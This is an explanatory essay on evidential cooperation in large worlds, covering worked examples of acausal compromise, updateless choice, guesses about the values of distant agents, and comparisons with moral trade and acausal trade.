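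Finally, cooperation must offer both sides a gain. Suppose a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples rule separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel one ruler uses for the other's goal is lost to their own, so they have no reason to trade. If practice made each more efficient, dividing their steel between both products would leave them worse off than specialising. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, since most resources serve some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For instance, a society can be both happy and virtuous.

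### When one side can do more

A trade in paperclips and staples becomes possible if one side can help the other cheaply. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes Alice, who wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, who lives far away, wants staples and can make either product for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

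Suppose first that Alice and Bob are the only two agents, and that each one's cooperating makes the other's 10 percentage points more likely. Then no exchange is worthwhile for both of them. To gain from giving up one paperclip, Alice would need Bob to make more than ten in return, but Bob expects to gain only 0.6 staples from the six she would make, so he wouldn't give up more than that.

Now suppose there are a million Alices and a million Bobs, and that an agent who cooperates can expect the share of cooperators to be 20 percentage points higher among her own kind and 10 points higher among the other kind. Each Alice who cooperates gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each Bob who cooperates gives up k staples to make k paperclips. If Alice cooperates, she can expect 100,000 more Bobs to make k paperclips each and 200,000 more Alices to give up one each, so she gains if k is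 above 2. If Bob cooperates, he can expect 100,000 more Alices to make six staples each and 200,000 more Bobs to give up k each, so he gains if k is below 3. At k = 2.5, Alice expects a net gain of 50,000 paperclips and Bob expects a net gain of 100,000 staples.

Finnveden derives a general condition for such a deal to exist, which we can write as

r_A × r_B × m_A × m_B > 1.

Here r_A is Alice's correlation with the Bobs divided by her correlation with the other Alices, and r_B is the equivalent for Bob. Alice can make m_A units for Bob for each unit she gives up, and Bob can make m_B units for her for each unit he gives up. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5. If Alice had to pay $6 for a staple as well, the product would be 0.25 and no deal would be possible. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, r_A and r_B might both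 be as low as 0.01, and m_A × m_B would have to be above 10,000.

The condition doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If there were ten times as many Alices, each Bob would have to give up between 20 and 30 staples for each paperclip an Alice gave up, but a deal would still be possible. The Bobs would soon run out of resources at that rate, so in practice each Alice might give up only a tenth of a paperclip. In the simpler model with two value systems, the terms of the exchange were fixed, so a majority needed a larger benefit to justify cooperating.

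Finnveden's calculation assumes that everyone knows the relevant numbers and knows that the others know them. That is a strong assumption, because an agent may reasonably take her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common. Suppose the Alices believe they outnumber the Bobs two to one, while the Bobs believe the reverse. The Alices would then need k to be above 4 and the Bobs would need it below 1.5, so they would fail to trade even though they could have made a deal if they had agreed on the numbers.

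### Guessing what distant agents want

Oesterheld suggests two ways to estimate the values of agents we can't observe. We can study what humans value, especially those who accept ECL, and we can study the processes that shape values. He would combine the two by asking whether evolution would favour a given human attitude elsewhere or whether that attitude is an accident of our history.

On conventional views of physics, nearly all agents evolved or descend from agents that did. Evolution often favours helping those who can help in return, so Oesterheld is fairly confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying some other agents' preferences. He is also sure that extraterrestrials generally care less than we do about the Bible or the United States.

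Studying cultural evolution, the process that determines which ideas spread, may help us understand how cooperators differ from their neighbours. People with unusual values have more to gain from cooperation, and those who enjoy strange thought experiments are more likely to come across the idea. The evidence from Earth is thin. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld used, the strongest correlation he reports between answers to Newcomb's problem and any other view was only 0.15. In surveys of LessWrong, an online community interested in rationality, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. Its members were also overwhelmingly liberal, but early enthusiasts may not resemble those who come later, just as the typical computer user of 1970 was very different from the typical user today.

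Only an agent's wishes about distant places matter for ECL. For example, a person may support legalising cannabis but dislike her own daughter smoking it, and distant agents need to know only what she wants for strangers. Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about remote things and focus on their central features, which may make these wishes easier to guess.

Oesterheld describes a 2013 study in which Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or a large increase in atheists. The only reliable predictor of support for a change was the belief that it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty and economic development predicted support less consistently. If other species are similar, cooperators should care about how virtuous people are, not just how happy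 they are. But the researchers didn't ask about overall welfare, and participants may have valued kindness because they thought it would make people happier. Participants were also imagining their own society's future, not an alien civilisation.

It is also unclear whether to go by what agents want now or by their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more. A thirsty woman who doesn't know that her glass of water is poisoned wants to drink it, but her idealised preference is not to. Idealising moral views is harder, because the order in which people, even philosophers, hear arguments can affect what they conclude.

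It is also easy to idealise other people's values until they match your own. Oesterheld is tempted to think that environmentalists would want to intervene in nature if they thought more about wild animal suffering. But he wouldn't want them to assume that he would love untouched nature if he spent more time in it. He therefore recommends idealising each agent's values in the way that agent would endorse, though he admits that we have little idea what that would be.

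Oesterheld considers it possible that most of the cooperators are artificial intelligences or emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of biological brains, rather than evolved beings. Emulations could copy themselves and run faster than brains, so they might come to outnumber the species that created them. An AI might share its makers' values, or have very different ones if they failed to give it the goals they intended.

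Finnveden guesses that civilisations run by misaligned AIs are not much more numerous, on average, than those with evolved values. He also thinks we have less reason to expect our choices to correlate with theirs. If he is right, including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations in general.

He has also tried to estimate how much our values overlap with those of the average evolved civilisation, excluding civilisations that care only about their own region. He gives a one-third probability that our values will turn out to be simple, like a concern for pleasure, in which case he supposes that a third of these civilisations share them. Otherwise our values are complex, and he supposes that we would value benefits to other civilisations a tenth as much as benefits to ourselves. The overlap is then 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10, or about 0.18, which he used to estimate how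 much priority to give other civilisations. None of these inputs is based on data, so the calculation is most useful for showing which questions matter.

### Acting on so little knowledge

Many people have told Oesterheld that, given how little we know about distant values, we should stick to our own. His main reply is that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth shared your values, you might be justified in giving little weight to any other particular set. But people disagree a great deal, so whatever you value, other value systems are probably about as common here, and you have no reason to assume that yours is more common elsewhere.

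This is a good reply to someone who would give her own values extra weight in the compromise because she is surer of them. But it doesn't address what cooperators lose by guessing each other's values wrongly. Suppose a distant agent could add 100 to your values if she knew them, but has only a 1 in 20 chance of guessing them correctly, and a wrong guess does nothing for you. Her help is worth only 5 to you on average. If you find it hard to work out what agents like her want, they probably find it just as hard to work out what you want.

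Cooperators can reduce this loss by producing things that many value systems favour. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something everybody values, such as happy, flourishing civilisations. She values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares very little about simulations of anyone else.

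Suppose a million people each have a galaxy, which they can use either to simulate themselves or to produce a good they all value. Each person gets 1,000 units of value from simulating herself and one unit from every galaxy devoted to the shared good. If they all simulate themselves, each gets 1,000 units, but if they all produce the shared good, each gets a million. A person who switched to the shared good alone would lose 999 units, but she would come out ahead in expectation if her switching were evidence that each of the others was just over 0.1 percentage points more likely to switch. Forethought tentatively concludes that we should encourage ECL, along with other ways of getting people to fund such goods.

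Oesterheld makes a similar argument for giving more weight to widely shared concerns, such as welfare, justice and freedom, than to personal or tribal ones. Tribal concerns are also often unpopular with other tribes, so it isn't clear that satisfying them would be good under a compromise. But he thinks the argument is weaker than it first appears, because it assumes that an agent will give up some of what she alone wants in return for enough of what everyone wants. Many people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until they have enough of it, and an agent with only personal concerns would lose by giving more weight to shared ones. People can also use the same word for different values. For example, progressives may regard inequality of wealth as unfair, while libertarians say the same about redistribution.

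Suffering may be a better candidate, because agents with very different ideas of a good future might still agree that suffering is bad. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share our concern about suffering as share our idea of a good future, but that our choices correlate only half as strongly with theirs. That would multiply the value of reducing suffering, relative to bringing about that future, by five. The argument depends on the view that a good future has to get many specifically human details right. Its conclusion is also convenient for anyone who already prioritizes suffering, as Oesterheld does.

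Even a reliable list of shared goods would leave many questions open. Oesterheld thinks it is currently impossible to say which side a compromise would favour in the debates about abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty, and he would leave much of the work to later agents who know more about what others value.

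## Should agents decide as if they had not yet learned their own position?

The more cooperators learn about each other's values, the better they can serve those values. But other kinds of knowledge can remove their reason to cooperate. An agent's choice is evidence about what the others will do only while she is unsure what they will do. And if she learns she is in a strong position, she may no longer gain from the compromise.

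### When knowledge destroys cooperation

Oesterheld illustrates the first danger with a story about a devious postal worker. You are playing the donation game by post with 19 other players. Writing C (cooperate) adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and writing D (defect) adds $5 to your own. You have written C on your postcard. The postal worker reads it and tells you that she and her colleagues have bet on players' replies for years and now predict them almost flawlessly. She says she is highly confident that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, then gives you back the card and a pen so that you can change your answer.

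If you trust her, you should expect one other cooperator whether you send C or D. C would get you $2 and D would get you $7, so you switch to D. But she has told all the other players her predictions too, and most of them defected for the same reason. The 19 defectors get $7 each, but if everyone had cooperated, each player would have got $38. A more hopeful prediction would not have helped, because a player who hears that everyone else will cooperate gets $43 by defecting and only $38 by cooperating. Each player would like to be the only one to hear a prediction, but they all end up with less when everyone hears one.

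Knowing your own position can be just as harmful. On the donation ladder, each player either gives $5 to the next person or takes $2 for herself. If 100 players always choose alike and don't know their positions, giving is worth $4.95 on average to each of them. But if they all learn their positions, No. 1 takes the $2 because nobody is above her. No. 2 can work this out, so she expects nothing from No. 1 whatever she does, and also takes the $2. No. 3 predicts what No. 2 will do, and so on down the list, so No. 42 takes the $2 only because she has thought about the 41 players above her.

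Oesterheld suggests that players far from the top could ignore this chain of reasoning. No. 42 is in nearly the same situation as No. 41, so if she gives, players with similar numbers probably will too. But an argument is hard to ignore once you have understood it, and No. 1 would still do better by taking the money.

### Choosing a policy in advance

One remedy for the harmful information is to be an updateless agent, who follows the policy she would have chosen before learning her own situation. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might learn, so she still reacts to what she learns. If she bites into an apple and it tastes foul, she throws it away, because the best policy was to eat good apples and throw away foul ones.

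Updateless choice makes a difference in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the trustworthy predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands on tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, a commitment to pay would have been worth $4,950 on average (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100), so you would have made it if you could.

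Nobody can foresee every such case, so Oesterheld recommends one general commitment to do whatever you would have committed to before you got your information. He thinks that someone who had always reasoned correctly about decision theory would pay Omega even if she had never considered the mugging. She would also send C after hearing the postal worker's prediction, and if all the players were like her, the postal worker would have no mass defection to predict. On the ladder, No. 1 would give up $2 and get nothing, because the policy of giving was worth $4.95 to her before she knew her number.

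### The remote-controlled cake maker

The same question arises when agents choose the weights for a compromise. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents have opposite tastes. Agent 1 values a unit of strawberry cake at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, and agent 2 values them the reverse way. On day one, neither has any cake. On day two, each will receive two buttons that control a distant machine, and both will learn which flavour it makes. Each agent can press only one button, either to send herself 1 unit of cake or to send the other agent 1.2 units. They can't communicate, but they reason alike about cooperation. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely.

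On day one, the agents are in symmetrical positions, so a natural compromise is to maximise the plain sum of their utilities. If the machine turns out to make vanilla cake, agent 2 should keep her unit, which adds 2 to the sum, and agent 1 should send 1.2 units to agent 2, which adds 2.4. Agent 2 then gets 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to her, and agent 1 gets nothing. If it makes strawberry cake, the roles are reversed.

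If the agents wait until day two, this compromise looks unfair. Once they know the machine makes vanilla, they might count agent 1's utility double, to make up for her caring less about the cake. Each agent should then send 1.2 units to the other.

| | Utility if the machine makes your favourite | Utility if it makes the other flavour | Expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
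| Weights reset on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Weights fixed on day one | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

On day one, both agents should want to fix the weights, even if they aren't completely ignorant of the flavour. An agent prefers fixed weights to reset ones as long as she thinks her favourite has more than a 37.5% chance, so both prefer fixed weights if the chance of strawberry is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

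Now suppose the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 would have had a payoff of 1 without any compromise, and the fixed weights leave her with nothing. A strawberry machine would have made the arrangement worthwhile for her, but there isn't one. Agent 2 wants to keep the fixed weights and agent 1 wants new ones, so they no longer have the same reason to make the same choice. Should agent 1 still comply with the fixed weights?

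### Trading with the unlucky elsewhere

In a large world, she may have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on updatelessness. Suppose there are a million such pairs, half of them with strawberry machines, and each agent cares about cake for people with her tastes wherever they live. An agent 1 with a vanilla machine can keep cake worth 1 to her or send her partner cake worth 2.4. Elsewhere, an agent 2 with a strawberry machine has the same choice. So the unlucky agents are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. By the earlier condition for two equally large groups, complying is better for each of them if her correlation with unlucky agents who share her tastes is less than 2.4 times her correlation with those who don't.

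Oesterheld doubts, for a similar reason, that cooperators would often want to change the weights. Even if you learn that a compromise costs you something in your own universe, it may benefit your values in others. To know that it is a bad deal overall, you would need to know reliably what decisions agents face throughout the multiverse and how those decisions affect different values.

But this applies only to luck that varies from place to place. If every machine made vanilla cake, no agent 2 would be in the unlucky position, and an agent 1 who complied would get nothing for her values anywhere. Updatelessness therefore matters most to ECL when an agent learns something that holds for the world as a whole, such as that her values are unusually common among cooperators or that agents who share them have most of the power. If she bargains from this knowledge, she will offer others only what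 it takes to keep them in the deal. An updateless agent would instead keep to what she would have agreed to before she knew it, which may mean giving the others far more, even if she ends up worse off than with no compromise at all.

Oesterheld imagines that the laws of the multiverse might allow some civilisation to "reprogram" parts of it, using up a resource that everyone shares. A civilisation that discovered how to do this would be tempted to stop compromising. He concludes that such knowledge could be harmful, and that it would be important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they encounter it.

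In Treutlein's earlier example, three quarters of the players are of type 1 and a quarter are of type 2. He doesn't present it as a case of updateless choice, but it helps quantify the stakes. Each player's type is independent of the others', so a player who learns her own type learns nothing about anyone else's. Both types therefore agree on all the relevant facts about the other players, but they can still disagree about how much each type's gains should count in the bargain.

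Treutlein weights each type's gains by its prior probability, meaning the probability that a player has that type before she learns her own. He takes this weighting from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who derived it in 1972. One advantage is that the result doesn't change if we relabel half the players of one type as a new type with the same values and options. He also finds the weighting reasonable on grounds of fairness, since the more probable type occupies more universes in expectation. The table compares his result with two alternatives. In the last row, a player who doesn't yet know her type maximises the average of the two types' utilities, weighted by how likely she is to be each.

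| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both types' gains count equally | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Gains count by prior probability | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Players choose before learning their type | 0.95 | 0.32 |

A type 2 player gains least from the compromise in the last row, where players decide as though they didn't know their types. She still gains something here, but this approach doesn't guarantee that. It also requires comparing the two types' utilities on one scale, which the Nash bargaining solution avoids.

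### What an evidential agent would commit herself to

The case for updateless choice relies on what an agent would have committed to. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an evidential decision theorist would make a narrower commitment than full updatelessness. He assumes that the agents can't observe or predict one another's choices. This assumption fits ECL, except where a distant superintelligence might already know what we do.

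Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each choose either a program that always defects or an updateless program that maximises expected utility according to its owner's original beliefs. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either program, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same move. But she doesn't think her choice of program is evidence about which program Bob will choose or how it will play.

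If Alice picked the updateless program, it would cooperate, because it would calculate that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice expects to receive the same amount from Bob's program whichever program she picks, so she picks the defecting one and saves $1. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an evidential agent wants her successors, including her own future self, to help those with whom she is correlated now, but not those with whom only the successors will be correlated.

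If he is right, an agent can commit to the compromise now so that she will still uphold it whatever she may learn later. But she has no reason to take on obligations that she would have accepted only before she learned what she already knows.

### Which evidence is worth having?

Finnveden also asks whether agents should try to find out how strongly they are correlated. When their situations are symmetrical, the answer agrees with common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test would show whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.1, which they consider equally likely. If Alice pays without testing, she expects 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 in return, for an expected loss of 10 cents. If she tests and pays only when the correlation is 0.5, she has an expected gain of 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents overall. She should therefore take the test if it costs less than 25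 cents.

The answer is stranger when choices are evidence in only one direction, as in the earlier circle of three agents. Suppose Alice's choice may be evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. Each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent. Each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to another, and testing a link costs 10 cents. As before, Alice should help the agent whose choice may be evidence about her own, here Carol, but she can make her help depend on different conditions.

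| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Help Carol without testing anything | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.90 |

If Alice adopts the second policy, she should expect Bob to help her only if his choice is evidence about Carol's, which halves the help she gets. If she adopts the third, Bob tests whether her choice is evidence about his, and helps her in exactly those cases where her policy had any bearing on what he would do. She therefore saves money without losing any of his help. Agents in this position should investigate whose choices are evidence about their own, and needn't ask whose choices their own are evidence about. Finnveden calls this "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling.

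Agents can be worse off for taking some evidence into account. If Alice takes her own decision as given, she can learn nothing more about it from Carol's choice, so she would never help Carol. Finnveden shows that other evidence doesn't have this effect if nobody can predict anybody else. Such evidence can raise or lower an estimate of the correlation, but the average stays the same. For example, a test might replace an estimate of 0.3 with either 0.5 or 0.1, both equally likely.

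Finnveden also warns against learning too much about one's bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, and both would benefit from agreeing that whoever does will help the other. Once they know who has the power, that person has no reason to agree. Finnveden doesn't expect it to be very difficult to design an agent that avoids this problem, but he knows of no neat procedure for doing so.

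### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent's own existence is also information. On one view, it is evidence for worlds that contain many agents like her, because such worlds offer more chances for someone in her position to exist. This view can lead an evidential decision theorist to make mistakes.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a world contains one agent or nine identical ones. Each agent can accept a bet on behalf of a charity. If there are nine agents, the charity gains $1 for each who accepts. If there is only one, the charity loses $20 if that agent accepts. Before the toss, accepting is a bad policy because its expected value is 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5.50.

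An agent finds that she exists and raises her probability for the crowded world to 90%. As an evidentialist, she also reasons that if she accepts, all nine agents in that world will accept. She values accepting at 0.9 × $9 − 0.1 × $20 = $6.10, so she takes the bet. She has counted the nine agents twice, first in the probability of the crowded world and then in the payoff. If she had left the probability at 50%, she would have refused. She would also have refused if she had kept the 90% but counted only her own contribution, as a causal decision theorist would, because accepting would then be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $20 = −$1.10.

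The same mistake can arise in the argument for acting on a modest credence in a large world. Suppose you start with a one-in-a-billion credence that the world contains a million agents like you, and otherwise expect to be the only one. Cooperating would gain your values 0.01 per agent in the large world and lose them 1 in the small one. The expected gain is 0.00001 and the expected loss is about 1, so you shouldn't cooperate. But if you treat your existence as evidence for the large world, your credence in it rises to about one in a thousand. The expected gain is then about 10, and cooperating seems clearly better.

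An updateless agent avoids the mistake because she keeps her original probabilities. This is only a limited argument for being updateless, since an evidentialist can also avoid the mistake by denying that her existence is evidence for crowded worlds.

### Which earlier standpoint?

An updateless agent must decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. For the owners of the cake maker, the obvious choice is to set aside everything they learned after day one. People have no such obvious starting point, because they already knew a good deal about their values and circumstances before they heard of ECL. They could reason as though they didn't know which planet they lived on, how much power they had, or what they valued, and each choice might lead to a different compromise.

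The argument from precommitment becomes much weaker if agents set aside knowledge of their own values. The cake owners knew their tastes on day one, so each could see that fixed weights would serve her tastes better on average. An agent who doesn't know what she values can't make that judgement. She could average over all the values she might turn out to have, but she would need a probability for each and a common scale for comparing them. Finding such a scale was already one of the main difficulties in choosing weights.

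Agents may also start from different probabilities. Finnveden points out that they could then both expect to gain from betting on their disagreement. Suppose Alice thinks a test has a 10% chance of a positive result, while Bob thinks the chance is 50%. If Alice helps Bob when the result is positive and Bob helps Alice when it is negative, she expects to receive help nine times as often as she gives it, while Bob expects to give and receive help equally often. An updateless agent would have to honour such a bet even after learning that her starting probabilities were badly wrong. Treutlein's assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities rules out such bets.

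It is also unclear why someone who already knows her position should honour a commitment she never made. No. 1 on the ladder can agree that committing to give would once have been wise, but she didn't commit, and giving now costs her $2 with no prospect of a return. Oesterheld mentions justifications of updateless choice that don't depend on precommitment, but considers them less obvious and not well established, and doesn't rely on them.

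The objection is weaker for someone who doesn't yet know her position. Humans know almost nothing about how common their values are among distant cooperators, or how much power agents with those values have. An evidentialist who can bind herself therefore has a reason to commit now to a compromise that she might later want to leave, even if she rejects updateless choice as a general theory.

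## How does it differ from other kinds of trade and compromise?

People usually commit to a compromise by making a deal. In ECL there is no deal, and the agents who compromise never meet. This makes ECL easy to confuse with other reasons for helping people whose values you don't share, but those reasons can sometimes lead to different actions.

Suppose Mara, the suffering reducer, runs a mine on a lifeless moon and spends the profits on reducing suffering. Her machines are about to reach a cavern of giant crystals. No sentient being will ever live there, and she doesn't value beauty. Going around the cavern would lose her 1 unit of what she values, but it would be worth 100 units to agents who want such places to exist. Under ECL, she should go around it if doing so is strong enough evidence that agents with other values are relieving suffering where they live. The table compares this reason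 with others she might have.

| | What links the parties | What you need to know | Does pretending pay? | Who benefits from your help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECL | Similar reasoning | Roughly what similar reasoners value | No | Cooperators in general |
| Acausal trade by simulation | Predictions of each other | How a particular partner would act | Only if it fools the partner's model of you | That partner |
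| Ordinary cooperation | Repetition, reputation, enforcement | How others have behaved | Yes, if nobody finds out | People who can repay you |
| Moral trade | An agreement | What the other side values, does, and would have done anyway | Yes, if nobody finds out | Both sides of the deal |
| Moral uncertainty | Nothing, since only one agent is involved | How credible each moral view is | There is nobody to deceive | Whoever matters on the views you find credible |

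### Sincerity and cheating

Suppose Mara has a neighbour, Nils, who loves the crystals. In ordinary cooperation, she gains by sparing the cavern because of how he responds. He may return the favour next year, tell others that she is reliable, or hold her to a contract. But he can respond only to what he finds out. If Mara fences off the entrance, announces that the cavern is protected and mines it from behind, she gets the same reward without giving up the mining. Oesterheld points out that ordinary cooperation therefore often focuses on signals. For example, governments present international agreements as important even when the practical gain is minor.

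Under ECL, the fence is useless because distant agents can't see it, and if Mara fakes her help, that is evidence that agents who reason as she does are faking theirs. Suppose that whichever option she takes, a distant art lover becomes five percentage points more likely to take the equivalent one. If the art lover's real help would be worth 100 to Mara, she gives up 1 by really sparing the cavern and gains 5 in expectation. If she builds the fence instead, she gives up 0.1 and gains only a slightly higher chance of faked help elsewhere, so she would do better to mine the cavern openly.

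Oesterheld makes the same point about half-hearted cooperation. Someone might talk at length about cooperation without trying very hard to serve other values, or spend her time worrying about how others could cheat. Either is evidence that similar agents are wasting their effort in the same way. He concludes that nobody can get the benefits of cooperation without sincerely serving other values. However, this gives an agent a reason to be sincere only if her choices are correlated with those of others. If they aren't, a contract could still restrain her, but ECL gives her no reason to spare the cavern.

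### Deals between people who disagree

Mara and Nils could also make a moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes as a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the paper's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important. Even opponents can trade in this way. Rebecca and Christopher are about to give $1,000 each to campaigns for and against gun control, and their donations would roughly cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there.

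In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred accept that ECL is a kind of moral trade across the multiverse, with some qualifications. We can help distant agents only by changing things where we live, so we can't, for example, give them ice cream. Their wishes also needn't be moral. If they want green triangles in our region because they find them funny, that counts too.

Moral trade needs two kinds of trust that ECL doesn't. The first, which Ord calls factual trust, is each side's belief that the other is keeping the bargain. Annual checks can help, as can money in escrow that a cheat would forfeit. The second is counterfactual trust, the belief that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. For example, Mara's machines might never have been able to reach the cavern, in which case Nils is paying her for nothing. This is hard to check, because even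 Mara may not know what she would have done without the deal.

In ECL, Mara has no partner to check on, and the correlation Δ already leaves out help she would have received anyway. But she cannot verify her estimate of Δ.

Ord notes that trust may be a particular problem for consequentialists. Under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation. This is less clear for a consequentialist who accepts EDT, because breaking her promise is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are breaking promises that would serve her values if kept.

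### Ordinary reasons to be kind

Brian Tomasik, who discussed ECL with Oesterheld before the 2017 paper, had already argued for compromise on causal grounds. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he suggested that when agents with different values compete for power, each may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

*Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) gives an example in which two clubs promote rival text editors at a fair. Each club can either help organise the fair, which brings both clubs 10 sign-ups, or improve its own booth, which brings that club 15. Each considers the other's editor harmful and counts every sign-up for it as the loss of half a sign-up of its own.

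| | Rival helps with the fair | Rival improves its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| You help with the fair | 10 | −2.5 |
| You improve your own booth | 20 | 7.5 |

The table shows your club's payoff. If the fair happens only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If it happens every year and a club neglects the organising this year, its rival may do the same next year.

Tomasik adds that people feel gratitude, that a reputation for fairness is useful, and that each act of kindness strengthens a norm that benefits everyone. His rule, based on these and other reasons, is to help other value systems when you can do a lot for them while giving up little yourself. Oesterheld's rule of thumb for ECL is almost the same, and under both rules Mara should spare the cavern while Nils is around and on good terms with her. Someone who doubts ECL can therefore still have good reason to help other value systems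 in many of the same cases.

The two rules differ when the people Mara could help are hostile or absent. Under Tomasik's rule, she would give more help to powerful groups and stop helping those that act against her. If the only crystal lovers nearby belonged to a sect that kept sabotaging her projects, she would stop protecting crystals for them. Under ECL, she might still have reason to spare the cavern, because crystal lovers elsewhere could be cooperating.

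If nobody nearby cared about crystals and nobody would ever learn what Mara did, most of Tomasik's reasons would no longer apply. He still advises against secretly harming other values, because deception tends to be discovered and it is better to be someone who sincerely wants to help. He admits this may involve "a little bit of faith". ECL gives her the same reason to spare the cavern whether or not anyone is watching.

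### Trading by prediction

Acausal trade usually means an exchange between agents who can't interact but can predict each other. Nguyen and Aldred describe such a trader as thinking, "I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me." An agent engaged in ECL instead thinks that her doing something is evidence that others will do it too.

To trade in this way, Mara would have to pick out a particular crystal lover in another universe, Ivo, and model him in detail, perhaps from the source code of his mind. She would spare the cavern only if she predicted that he would relieve suffering, and he would do so only if he predicted that she would spare the cavern. This resembles tit for tat in repeated games, with predictions in place of past behaviour.

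Oesterheld explains that the main technical difficulty is infinite regress. Mara's prediction of Ivo depends on his prediction of her, which depends on her prediction of him, and so on. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this regress. *Acausal normalcy* recommends replacing simulations with arguments or formal proofs, some of which use ideas related to Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

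Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So the programs can prove that if the claim "both cooperate" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, and neither has to run the other.

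ECL requires only a belief that some agents reason similarly and a rough idea of what they want, not a model of any individual. Oesterheld therefore thinks humans can use it, whereas people usually discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AI. Treutlein also thinks acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

A trader also has to make her help conditional, because if Ivo predicts that Mara will spare the cavern whatever he does, he gets what he wants without giving anything in return. A comment on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, for example, proposes being generous to the civilisations you simulate only if you see them being generous to those they simulate. In ECL, Mara can spare the cavern without setting a condition. She isn't trying to influence anyone who is watching her, and her choice is evidence about similar agents even if none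 of them has ever modelled her.

### Threats and races to commit

Conditional trade makes threats possible. Ivo could resolve to create suffering unless he predicts that Mara will spare every crystal on her moon. This can influence her only if she models him well enough to discover his resolution, and in ECL she models nobody. An agent considering threats should also treat her decision to make them as evidence that similar agents are threatening what she values.

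Prediction can also lead to a race to commit first. Suppose Mara and Ivo could share a gain of 10, and Mara irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 9. If Ivo predicts this before committing himself, he does best to accept 1. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other will do, and if both demand 9, they reach no deal.

In a comment under the article she wrote with Aldred, Nguyen says that such races don't seem to make much sense in ECL. Nobody sees Mara's demand and gives way to it, and if she demands 9, that is evidence that others are making equally greedy demands. An agent may still have a reason to commit early, but it would be to preserve her correlation with others rather than to beat a rival.

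### Is there a sharp line between them?

Nguyen also says she is "really confused" about how ECL and acausal trade are related. Intuitively, she thinks ECL relies on a correlation between your decision and another agent's decision, while acausal trade relies on a correlation between your decision and the other agent's prediction of it. She doubts this is a fundamental difference, although it seems to matter in practice. For example, a trader usually wants to learn a lot about her partner and verify that he is cooperating, but in ECL such knowledge can remove the reason to cooperate.

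She adds that you could in principle do ECL with a rock. If you wanted a distant rock to fall, and sparing a cavern were somehow evidence that it would, you would have a reason to spare the cavern. But you probably couldn't make a conditional deal with the rock, because it can't predict you.

Another reader objects that ECL involves circular reasoning too. Suppose Mara resembles a distant agent in every way except that only she takes their correlation into account. That difference might break the correlation. Mara therefore has to work out whether her choice is still evidence about the other agent's once she has reasoned about the correlation, and doing so may look much like acausal trade. The reader would classify acausal trade as a special case of superrationality. Oesterheld suggests instead that superrationality is a special case of acausal trade, in which agents know of the correlation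 directly and don't need to model each other.

Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade, because in both, agents must predict others who are also predicting them. This is one of his reasons for applying bargaining theory to ECL. Another is his hope that a bargaining solution could serve as a Schelling point.

If Treutlein is right, ECL is more vulnerable to threats and commitment races than it first appears. An agent who relies only on a rough similarity has no rival to threaten or to race to commit first. But if she tries to improve her estimates by imagining in detail how others would respond to her commitments, she may have to consider what they would demand or threaten. Humans can't imagine these responses in much detail, so the problem is more serious for agents who can predict one another well.

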